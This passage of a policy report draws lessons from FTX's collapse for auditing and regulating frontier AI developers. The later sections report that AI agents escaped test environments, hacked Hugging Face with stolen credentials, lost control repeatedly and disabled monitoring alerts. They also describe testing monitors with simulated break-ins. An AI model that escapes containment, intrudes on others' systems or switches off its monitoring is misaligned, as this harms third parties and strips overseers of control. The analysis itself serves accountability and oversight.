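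An auditor who traced the two $400 million transfers in April 2022 could have raised the alarm before the largest losses. Auditors can fairly reply that a client who lies is hard to catch and that Alameda took much of the money after the second audit, but the chance to trace those transfers weakens that defence here.

The insurance fund was a simpler deception. FTX told customers that the fund would absorb losses when a trader's collateral ran out, and it displayed the fund's size on its website. Wang testified that the figure was false. Software multiplied the day's trading volume by a random number near 7,500, divided the result by a billion and added it to the displayed total. On a day with $10 billion of trades, the displayed fund grew by about $75,000. The growth looked natural because it followed real trading and varied randomly. FTX would have had trouble answering a request for the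 fund's bank statement or wallet address.

Brett Harrison, the president of FTX US, made the deposit insurance claim in July 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that direct deposits from employers sat in accounts insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC told the company in August to stop making such claims, and Harrison deleted the post. Federal insurance pays depositors when an insured bank fails, not when a crypto exchange does, and it never covers tokens. FTX US was not on the FDIC's public list of insured banks, which anyone could have checked. The agency could reject this assurance without seeing FTX's books, which may be why it was the one that a federal regulator challenged before the collapse.

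### Proof of reserves

After FTX fell, Binance and several other exchanges tried to reassure customers by publishing proof of reserves. In the first half of the check, an exchange proves its assets by listing its wallets and showing that it controls them, for example by signing a message with each wallet's private key. Anyone can then add up the balances on the blockchain.

The exchange builds a Merkle tree to prove what it owes customers. Software converts each customer's balance and an anonymous identifier into a short code, then combines the codes in pairs and adds the balances until one code and one total remain. The exchange publishes both. A customer who receives the codes along the path from their balance to the top can recompute the result and confirm that the total includes their balance. With a million customers, the path has only 20 steps.

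If an exchange understates its debts by omitting 100 customer accounts, and each owner has a 5 per cent chance of checking, the probability that nobody notices is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The exchange can cut the risk of being caught by omitting accounts dormant for years. It can also include accounts with negative balances, which lower the total without changing anyone else's entry. Alameda's account at FTX could fall billions of dollars below zero, so a simple Merkle tree would have subtracted Alameda's debt from what FTX owed everybody else. Some exchanges now add a cryptographic proof that no balance is negative.

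Even a perfect proof covers only tokens and customers. Suppose an exchange proves that it holds $10 billion in tokens and owes its customers $10 billion. It reports reserves of 100 per cent. It also owes lenders $3 billion and has no other assets, so it has $10 billion to meet debts of $13 billion. If it goes bankrupt, what customers get back depends on who has the first claim on the tokens:

| First claim on the tokens | Customers recover | Lenders recover |
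|---|---|---|
| Customers, because the tokens legally belong to them | $10 billion (100%) | Nothing |
| Nobody, so all creditors share equally | $7.7 billion (77%) | $2.3 billion (77%) |
| Lenders, who took tokens as collateral | $7 billion (70%) | $3 billion (100%) |

The exchange may even have passed because of the loan. If it had spent $3 billion of its customers' tokens, it could have borrowed the same amount the day before the check and repaid it the day after.

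An affiliate's debts can do the same damage. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that when its lenders demanded repayment in June 2022, Alameda paid them with FTX customers' money on Bankman-Fried's instructions. A proof of reserves done for FTX before that month would not have listed those lenders.

An honest monthly proof of reserves would still have exposed FTX's shortage of Bitcoin. A balance sheet that Bankman-Fried showed to potential rescuers in November 2022 listed no Bitcoin, although FTX owed customers about $1.4 billion of it. But the accounting firm Mazars stopped issuing proof-of-reserves reports for crypto companies in December 2022, days after publishing one on Binance. In March 2023 the PCAOB warned investors against relying on such reports, which it said are not audits.

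### What the Accord commits six companies to

No outside auditor has yet reported on an AI developer under the Accord. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Government statements now list SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, have not signed.

The Accord has four layers, set out in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

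1. Each company runs internal controls on its models during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and must stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
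4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The clause on hacking follows recent incidents at AI firms. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

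The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the company decides what "as intended" means. If a developer's policy is to review one in every hundred actions its agents take, and it does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more generally that companies remain free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

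On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would check. The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September it was to assess a company's controls, but in the December statement it is to "monitor model safety", which could be much broader or much vaguer.

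A company keeps the December promise by signing a contract, since the White House set no date for finishing an audit. It also faces no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the Accord morally binding. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

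The pledges may still have some legal force. A company that announced an audit without hiring anyone could face a case for deceiving consumers or investors, though one that hired an auditor for a very narrow job would probably be safe.

### Who may audit, and against what

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the Accord names no auditors. The Accord also does not define who qualifies as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the history of FTX supports her, since the firm that finally agreed to audit it did not understand the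 client. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

Illinois will make an outside audit a legal duty from 2028. Its version is stronger than the Accord's but still well short of what American law requires for the accounts of a public company:

| | The Accord | Illinois from 2028 | Accounts of a US public company |
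|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | An independent auditor that the developer chooses | An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB |
| Standard | The company's own intentions | General terms in the law | Detailed accounting and auditing standards |
| Access | For the company and auditor to agree | Probably for their contract to settle in detail | Whatever the auditor needs to support an opinion; misleading the auditor is illegal |
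| When | No date for a report | Every year | Within 60 to 90 days of the end of the financial year |
| If there is no audit | No penalty | The developer breaks state law | The company cannot file a valid annual report |

Two years is also a long wait in this industry. Until the first Illinois audits arrive, the public will depend on what companies volunteer under the Accord, on SAFA's planned certificates for auditors, and on tests that governments and research groups can arrange.

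### Whether accounting's model can work for AI

Financial accounts are measured in money, and an auditor can confirm most entries with someone outside the company, such as a bank or a customer. AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement. Two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, and they would have no outside record to settle the disagreement.

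In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says he thinks the model can work anyway. He proposes a written standard that lists the procedures a developer must follow before release, with auditors checking that it followed them. Much of the material for such a standard exists, because every major developer now publishes a framework naming the capabilities that would stop a launch. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. In his view, companies cannot themselves supply an independent person to check that the process happened. He writes that California registered inspectors in September 2026, and asks what they are supposed to inspect against.

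Gadinis would model the body that writes the standard on the international accounting board. The accounting profession founded that board in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed, and in 2001 it became independent of the profession. Since then its members have worked on the standards full-time, with no ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation has paid them. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no power over the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis prefers this design to a federal agency because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left almost every agency answerable to the president.

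An auditor can establish whether a developer ran its tests, who read the results and whether anyone overruled a warning, without being able to measure how safe the model is. An auditor can also measure some controls directly. If the auditor plants 100 simulated break-ins among an agent's actions and the monitoring system catches all of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than about 3 per cent of similar attempts. The result does not cover kinds of break-in that nobody thought to simulate, and a developer can follow every step of a procedure and still release a dangerous model. An honest AI audit would therefore be an opinion on the developer's conduct and controls, not a certificate that the model is safe.

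FTX shows that good standards are not enough either. American auditing standards required Prager Metis to give special attention to dealings between related companies, because fraud often passes through them, but the firm did not. Because Prager Metis had declared that it followed the standards, the SEC could prove its case by going through the requirements and showing which ones the firm had not met. Without a written standard, an AI auditor could do equally poor work and nobody could show that its report was false. This is a stronger reason to write a standard than any hope that it would make models measurable.

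The main difficulty is that the accounting board took 28 years to become independent, and it changed under pressure from a regulator that could refuse its rules. American auditors reviewed one another's work until the Enron scandal led Congress to create the PCAOB in 2002. AI developers face no comparable regulator yet, so a standards body could stay under its members' control for as long as they like.

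### Questions to ask about any audit

**Did the auditor examine the whole group or part of it?** A list of every company Bankman-Fried owned and its auditor would have shown no auditor for Alameda. An AI developer's list should include models that only its staff use and agents still in training or testing. The Accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so an audit of released products alone would not satisfy it.

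**Who hires and pays the auditor?** At American public companies, independent directors must choose the auditor so that managers don't pick their own examiner. The Accord gives a board committee oversight of the auditors but does not clearly let it choose them. Even so, a working committee would have been an improvement on FTX, where Ray found that many of the companies had never held a board meeting. Such directors may not be fully independent either, since Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold enough votes to decide who sits on their boards. An auditor that helped design a company's controls should not assess them.

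**What could the auditor see without relying on management?** Ellison testified that she drew up seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid the money Alameda had borrowed from FTX. An AI auditor needs raw logs, the same version of the model that the company uses, and private interviews with staff. Developers have shown that they can give deep access. According to Gadinis, METR had a month with unreleased models at four developers in the spring of 2026.

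**What will the public see?** FTX's audited accounts went to investors, and its customers had to take the auditors' clean opinions on trust. Under the Accord, the reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Some findings should stay secret, because describing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A company can still publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the standard used, the number of serious findings and how many it has fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak, a method for getting round a model's safeguards.

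**Who is liable if the opinion is false?** The SEC's case against Prager Metis concerned investors in FTX's shares, so it did nothing for the exchange's customers. The SEC also alleged that the firm had put indemnity clauses into more than 200 engagement letters with other clients. These clauses make the client cover the auditor's losses if someone sues, which gives the auditor less reason to be careful. The SEC treated them as a loss of independence. The Accord does not forbid them, so a legislator should ask to see the contract. Unlimited liability would be a mistake because it would drive away small non-profit evaluators, which are among the most skilled. A fairer rule would hold auditors responsible for false statements about what they examined and how, but not for every danger they failed to foresee.

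## Which FTX customers were protected, and by which rules

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, customers of LedgerX, the derivatives exchange it had bought a year earlier, still had access to their money. Customers of FTX Japan waited about three months. Customers of FTX.com and FTX US waited more than two years, and then received dollars instead of the tokens they thought they owned. Bankman-Fried controlled all four companies, and they faced the same crisis in the same week under different rules, so comparing them helps to show which rules protected customers.

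### How the money left FTX.com

Many customers' dollars never reached FTX. The exchange had trouble opening bank accounts in its early years, so customers wired deposits to accounts that belonged to Alameda or, later, to its subsidiary North Dimension. When a customer wired $1,000, Alameda's bank balance rose by $1,000 and FTX credited the customer with the same amount on its ledger. Alameda then owed FTX $1,000, but nothing prevented it from spending the money. The CFTC alleged in its lawsuit that FTX kept much of this debt in an account that insiders called "our Korean friend's account", where it did not appear under Alameda's name.

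Tokens left through the exchange's software, which exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation. Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges for Alameda into the code. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), which upheld the conviction, Judge Barrington Parker wrote that these privileges included a $65 billion line of credit and let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts. Prosecutors showed that on 31 July 2019 FTX changed the code to let Alameda's balance fall below zero. The same day, Bankman-Fried told a Twitter user that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

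A trading firm that quotes prices all day needs some credit because it may have to deliver a token moments before it receives payment. That could justify a modest credit line for trading, but not a right to withdraw other customers' assets from the exchange. Alameda's credit limit was about seven times what FTX.com owed all its customers when the exchange failed.

The arrangement held up while crypto prices were rising. According to Parker, Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021 but by only about $10 billion in June 2022, when its lenders recalled loans and it repaid them with customers' money. Much of the remainder was FTT and other tokens linked to FTX, which Alameda could not have sold quickly at their listed prices. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw.

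Bankman-Fried testified that he learned only in October 2022 that Alameda's account was $8 billion below zero. He said he was not alarmed, because Alameda still had about $10 billion more in assets than debts. Within days that margin had almost disappeared. But in Nishad Singh's account, Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX.

Estimates of the shortfall vary with the date and with what they count. Judge Kaplan put it at about $8 billion, while John Ray reported that FTX.com owed customers about $8.7 billion. Huang and Pettigrove quote Ray's finding that the group had mixed customers' deposits with company money "from the inception" of the exchange.

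Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued on appeal that customers of a margin exchange expect others to borrow their assets temporarily. Parker answered that only some customers had agreed to margin trading, and none had agreed to let FTX pass their money to Alameda under false pretences.

### The four companies

| | FTX.com | FTX US | LedgerX | FTX Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on customers' assets | Bahamian law of 2020, with few details on custody | State licences; no federal custody rule for spot trading | CFTC rules requiring segregation | Japanese law requiring segregation, with cash in trust and most tokens offline |
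| Who checked | The Bahamian securities commission, for the local company | State regulators | The CFTC, directly with outside custodians | Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), plus a yearly outside audit of segregation |
| What was missing | About $8.7 billion | About $141 million, by a 2024 estimate | Nothing | No reported shortfall |
| When customers got their assets | From February 2025, in dollars | From February 2025, in dollars | No interruption | From February 2023, in yen and tokens |

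The figure for FTX US comes from the bankruptcy estate's advisers. The bankruptcy court appointed Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor, to review their investigations. According to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), the shortfall came to light in the week of the collapse, when an executive named Zach Dexter compared two spreadsheets. He found that FTX US had $138.5 million in the bank but owed customers $184.7 million, and he urged his colleagues to cover the $46 million gap with the company's own cash.

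Bankman-Fried moved $46 million from Alameda's account on FTX US to another account on the same exchange. This reduced the recorded amount FTX US owed Alameda but brought in no money. Dexter and his colleagues then realised that the balances in the spreadsheets came from different dates, and that the total for customers' money included operating cash. The controller of FTX US called the calculation "nonsense".

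Bankman-Fried still claimed in January 2023 that FTX US was solvent. Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm for the companies that had put FTX US into bankruptcy, had an interest in proving him wrong. But his calculation counted cash held by LedgerX, a separate company under CFTC supervision, as available to FTX US customers. Cleary thought FTX US might have had shortfalls before November 2022 and recommended further investigation.

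Behnam told the Senate Agriculture Committee that LedgerX was "walled off" from the rest of the group. The separation that kept his staff out of the other FTX companies had also stopped those companies from taking LedgerX customers' money. Ray said LedgerX had a "solvent balance sheet" and "responsible management". The rules protected LedgerX's customers but not FTX's investment. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Bankruptcy Examiner Recommends Probe of LedgerX Sale* (2024) noted that FTX acquired LedgerX in a $300 million deal and sold it for $50 million.

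FTX Japan began as part of Liquid, a crypto company FTX bought in 2022. Japan had tightened its law on customers' assets after the Coincheck theft of 2018. From May 2020, an exchange had to place customers' cash in a trust and keep at least 95 per cent of their tokens in offline wallets. It also had to hold tokens of its own to match any customer tokens it kept online. If an exchange failed, its customers had first claim on the tokens it held for them.

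On 10 November 2022 the FSA ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan joined the American bankruptcy filing the next day, but the estate's lawyers concluded that customers' assets did not belong to the estate. Withdrawals reopened on 21 February 2023 through Liquid's older platform. Keeping customers' assets separate can therefore preserve their ownership without guaranteeing immediate access, particularly if a subsidiary depends on its parent's computer systems.

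### How far the comparison can go

The four companies come close to a natural experiment because they had the same controlling owner and went through the same market crash under different rules. The two with detailed segregation rules kept their customers' assets intact. This is better evidence that the rules protected customers than a comparison of FTX with an unrelated exchange, whose owner may simply have been honest.

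But the companies differed in more than their rules. FTX.com was by far the largest, so someone seeking billions of dollars would have taken them from there whatever rules the other companies followed. LedgerX also required customers to deposit the full amount they could lose, so there was much less lending to conceal.

The companies' histories are a bigger problem for the comparison. Bankman-Fried's team built FTX.com and FTX US but bought LedgerX and the Japanese exchange with their staff and systems already in place. LedgerX had been in the group for 13 months when FTX failed, and the Japanese business for about seven. Some of the protection may have come from employees who had learned their jobs under stricter management. Regulation probably explains part of that strictness, since those employees had spent years answering to the CFTC or the FSA.

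A licence alone did not protect customers. FTX's Australian arm held a financial services licence, and its customers also lost access to their money. The rules on who held the assets, and whether an outsider regularly confirmed they were there, better explain why some customers lost money and others did not. The law against fraud cannot explain it, because fraud was illegal in all of these places.

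### Missing rules and unenforced ones

The largest gap was the lack of federal rules for American spot exchanges. Neither American nor Bahamian rules effectively separated the exchange from its owner's trading firm, and no regulator had authority over the whole group. Protos' *FTX bankruptcy* reported that Ray's first filing sorted more than 130 companies into four groups, so even a diligent regulator of one company would have seen only a small part of the business.

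Other rules existed, but nobody enforced them in time. FTX stated in its May 2022 terms of service that customers kept ownership of their tokens and that it would not lend them out. American law also required a licence to transmit money, and Salame admitted running an unlicensed business, which used the bank accounts that received customers' deposits. Prosecutors also alleged that North Dimension had misled its bank about the account's purpose.

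These rules could be enforced only if somebody discovered a violation, and the people who knew had reasons to stay quiet. The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024) reported that six people, one of them an executive at FTX US, had raised problems and received settlements. Another ban on misusing customers' money would have had the same weakness, while regular checks with the banks and custodians would not have relied on employees to speak up.

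### What the Bahamian regulator could see

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas supervised a local company, FTX Digital Markets, not all of FTX.com. The company was incorporated in July 2021 and registered that September, but FTX did not add it to the exchange's customer terms until May 2022, according to a guide its liquidators prepared for creditors (FTX Digital Markets, 2024). For the first eight months after it was registered, then, the commission supervised a company that was not yet part of the contract with most of the exchange's customers.

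The commission could ask the local company for its records and question its managers. Alameda's bank accounts, and the code that exempted Alameda from FTX's limits, were outside the local company's books. But asking which banks received customers' dollars, and then calling those banks, would have led the commission to Alameda. There is no sign that the commission knew about the transfers before Salame told it. The commission then said that moving clients' assets to Alameda would have been contrary to normal governance and potentially unlawful.

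The commission's independence is also in question. Cleary's report describes a $1 million "bonus" that FTX paid to a former Bahamian official who was acting as a lawyer for the local company. Investigators concluded that the money was meant to secure her help with the company's registration, which she obtained within six weeks. FTX also gave $500,000 to an organisation owned by relatives of a high-ranking official. The investigators worked for an estate that was in dispute with the Bahamian authorities over FTX's assets. The payments do not prove that anyone at the commission took a bribe, but they are a good reason to ask how closely it examined the application.

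The dispute began over tokens that Bankman-Fried and Wang sent to the commission after the bankruptcy filing. A Bahamian court had authorised the transfer on 12 November, and the commission said it was protecting the assets. Thieves had taken hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens from FTX the night before, so its concern was reasonable. But Wang testified that Bankman-Fried preferred the Bahamian authorities because they "seemed friendly" and might leave him in control.

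On 10 November, FTX let Bahamian users withdraw their money while everyone else's accounts stayed frozen. Customers elsewhere then bought digital collectibles from Bahamian users at inflated prices, and the sellers withdrew the proceeds. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas denied that it had asked for this exception.

### Repayment at November 2022 prices

Customers' claims were valued as of 11 November 2022, when Bitcoin was worth about $16,900, close to a two-year low. The estate made its first payments on 18 February 2025, to customers with claims of up to $50,000.

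Finance Magnates' *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* puts the total for those small claims at 120 per cent, including interest. A customer with one Bitcoin therefore got about $20,200, enough to buy roughly a fifth of a Bitcoin at that day's price of about $95,000. An FTX Japan customer who withdrew one Bitcoin in February 2023 and kept it still had it two years later.

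Customers who had kept dollars at FTX did much better, since getting back 120 per cent of their money after 27 months was a good return. Those who held FTT got nothing for it, because the court valued the token at zero. Some customers sold their claims to investors in the early months, often for about ten cents on the dollar, so the later payments went to the buyers.

Customers with larger claims began to receive money in May 2025. According to FTX, the distribution of 31 March 2026 brought total payments to 100 per cent of allowed claims for FTX US customers and 96 per cent for FTX.com customers. FTX (2026) then announced about $900 million more for creditors on 31 July.

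The estate could pay this much partly because its investments had done well. FTX had put nearly $6 billion, including customers' money, into more than 500 companies, tokens and people, according to Cleary. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reports that the estate sold its Anthropic stake, which had cost $500 million, for $1.3 billion. The $117.6 billion figure is based on a hypothetical valuation of Anthropic and does not account for later dilution. The CFTC and the US tax authority also agreed to let customers be paid before most of their own claims.

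Bankman-Fried argues that these gains support his defence, because he had bought assets worth enough to repay everyone. Customers did lose much less, measured in November 2022 dollars, than people feared at the time, but that does not mean he had a right to invest their money. If Anthropic had failed, customers would have borne the loss without having agreed to the investment. A gain in 2024 also could not help a customer who needed to withdraw in November 2022.

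The appeals judges treated repayment as irrelevant. They relied partly on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court held that a person can commit fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss.

### The safeguards that mattered

Six safeguards account for most of the difference between the companies, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

- Segregation has the strongest evidence. LedgerX and FTX Japan had to keep customers' assets apart from their own, and their customers got everything back. Neither FTX.com nor FTX US faced a comparable rule for spot trading, and both had shortfalls. Segregation also preserved customers' ownership of their tokens in Japan, so they kept any later rise in price.

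- Inspection made segregation more than a promise. CFTC staff could check LedgerX's balances with the outside custodians who held them. At FTX US, representatives told regulators on 9 November 2022 that they could not immediately match the assets they held to the assets they had reported. An inspector who only read a company's own spreadsheets could have missed the same problem.

- Separation of the exchange from its owner's trading firm would have removed the main channel for the losses at FTX.com. Alameda received customers' deposits in its bank accounts and took tokens out through its special privileges. Legal separation had not been enough, so an effective rule would have to cover money, software and control.

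- Reach over affiliates matters most when an affiliate holds customers' assets. The Bahamian commission supervised a local company while much of the money sat with Alameda. LedgerX's customers were safe even though the CFTC could not examine the rest of the group, because outside custodians held their assets and the other FTX companies could not get at them.

- An independent board has weaker evidence behind it, since no company in the comparison differed from the others only in its directors. But several people inside FTX knew about the missing money before the public did. Can Sun, the general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for it and that the facts supported none. Independent directors would have given him and Singh someone to tell who did not answer to Bankman-Fried. They would have helped customers only if they had then acted.

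- Records let an outsider find a shortfall and trace its cause. Ray found a "complete absence of trustworthy financial information", and Fortune (2023) reported that FTX executives did not even have a full list of their employees. In 2024 the estate's lawyers said that poor records would make it difficult to establish what had caused the hole at FTX US.

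## Writing the missing safeguards into AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws regulating frontier AI developers. These laws include weaker versions of some safeguards that protected customers of LedgerX and FTX Japan, and leave out others. Before adding the missing safeguards, legislators have to work out what each would mean for a company that doesn't hold customers' money.

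### What the four laws require

The three state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each covers companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also report serious incidents and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

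California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

The three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

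The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model that a company places on the European market. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the states'. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because they all depend mainly on developers assessing and disclosing their own risks.

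### The Hugging Face intrusion

City & State PA (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and of a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment was supposed to be isolated. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

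The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers four kinds of event:

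- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

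Nobody reported deaths, injuries or $1 billion of damage, so only the last kind of incident could have applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois define an incident in the same way, so their shorter deadline of 72 hours would probably have made no difference. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm. That wording fits the July events much better, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

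Other SB 53 duties did apply. A large developer must follow its own published framework, including the parts on internal use, and must not mislead the public about it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, separately accused OpenAI of violating the same law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

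Fifteen states asked OpenAI for answers about the intrusion. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

Bonta's complaint relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered his subpoenas mostly with information it had already published. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from these practices. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since published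 technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company asked the state in August to amend the law to "expand safeguards".

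### Inspection and records

Of the safeguards in the FTX case, inspection applies most directly to AI. CFTC staff checked LedgerX's customer balances every day with the custodians that held them. An AI inspector has no balances to verify but can check, for example, whether a test environment had a route to the internet or whether staff ran the tests the company promised in its framework.

None of the three states gives officials a routine right to examine AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law puts a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's 2015 virtual-currency rules. Those rules require the department to examine each crypto licensee at least once every two years. The New York State Senate's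 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office collect documents, write rules and charge developers for its costs, but does not let it examine developers.

State attorneys general can demand records once they have something to investigate. The CFTC had much the same power over spot crypto exchanges in 2022. The European Commission can go further. If the documents it demands are not enough, it can test a model or appoint experts to do so. A state could copy these powers and add a right of access that does not depend on suspicion, like the one the CFTC had at LedgerX. That right would need to cover unreleased models, since one of the two models in the July test had not been released.

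Records are also a close match, since an AI developer's logs of what its agents did are the equivalent of an exchange's ledger. The three state laws require developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and Illinois's also covers audit reports. None of them clearly requires developers to keep agents' logs.

A rule on logs would also have to specify where they are stored. Boone reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI found agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. LedgerX's outside custodians kept their own records, which nobody at FTX could edit. A cloud provider could similarly hold a copy of a developer's logs. Logs of ordinary customer use contain private information and would be expensive to store, so the strictest rule could apply only to internal tests.

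### Separating those who certify a model from those who profit from it

FTX and Alameda had the same owner, and Alameda could take FTX customers' assets. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest when it both judges whether a model is safe and earns money from releasing it. The comparison is loose, because investigators could trace Alameda's transfers, whereas a manager who wants to launch a product may honestly read an unclear test result too optimistically. Completely separating the two roles is also impractical, because the people who know a model best are usually the ones who built it.

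Illinois has gone furthest by requiring a yearly outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, and its report must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

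But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which depends heavily on the developer's own framework, and the developer still chooses the auditor. The developer would have less influence over auditors if a state agency assigned them from an approved list, at the developer's expense.

New York considered outside audits too, but its final law dropped them along with whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out that ban.

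FTX's code also exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation, which has a closer parallel in AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it experiments with and trains its models. There can be a good reason for this, because a developer can't measure a model's capabilities if the model refuses to try. But an exemption is dangerous if, like Alameda's, it is almost unlimited and unknown to outsiders. A law could make developers keep a register of every internal exemption from their normal safeguards, stating who approved it, what replaces the missing protection and when it ends. FTX would have left Alameda off such a register, so inspectors would have to compare the register with the software.

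### Affiliates, internal models and the board

Each regulator of an FTX company could see only part of the group. State AI laws mention affiliates mainly to count their revenue toward the $500 million threshold, so that a rich company cannot avoid it by training its models in a small subsidiary. But the duties fall on the company that does the training. A court might apply them more widely, since the New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

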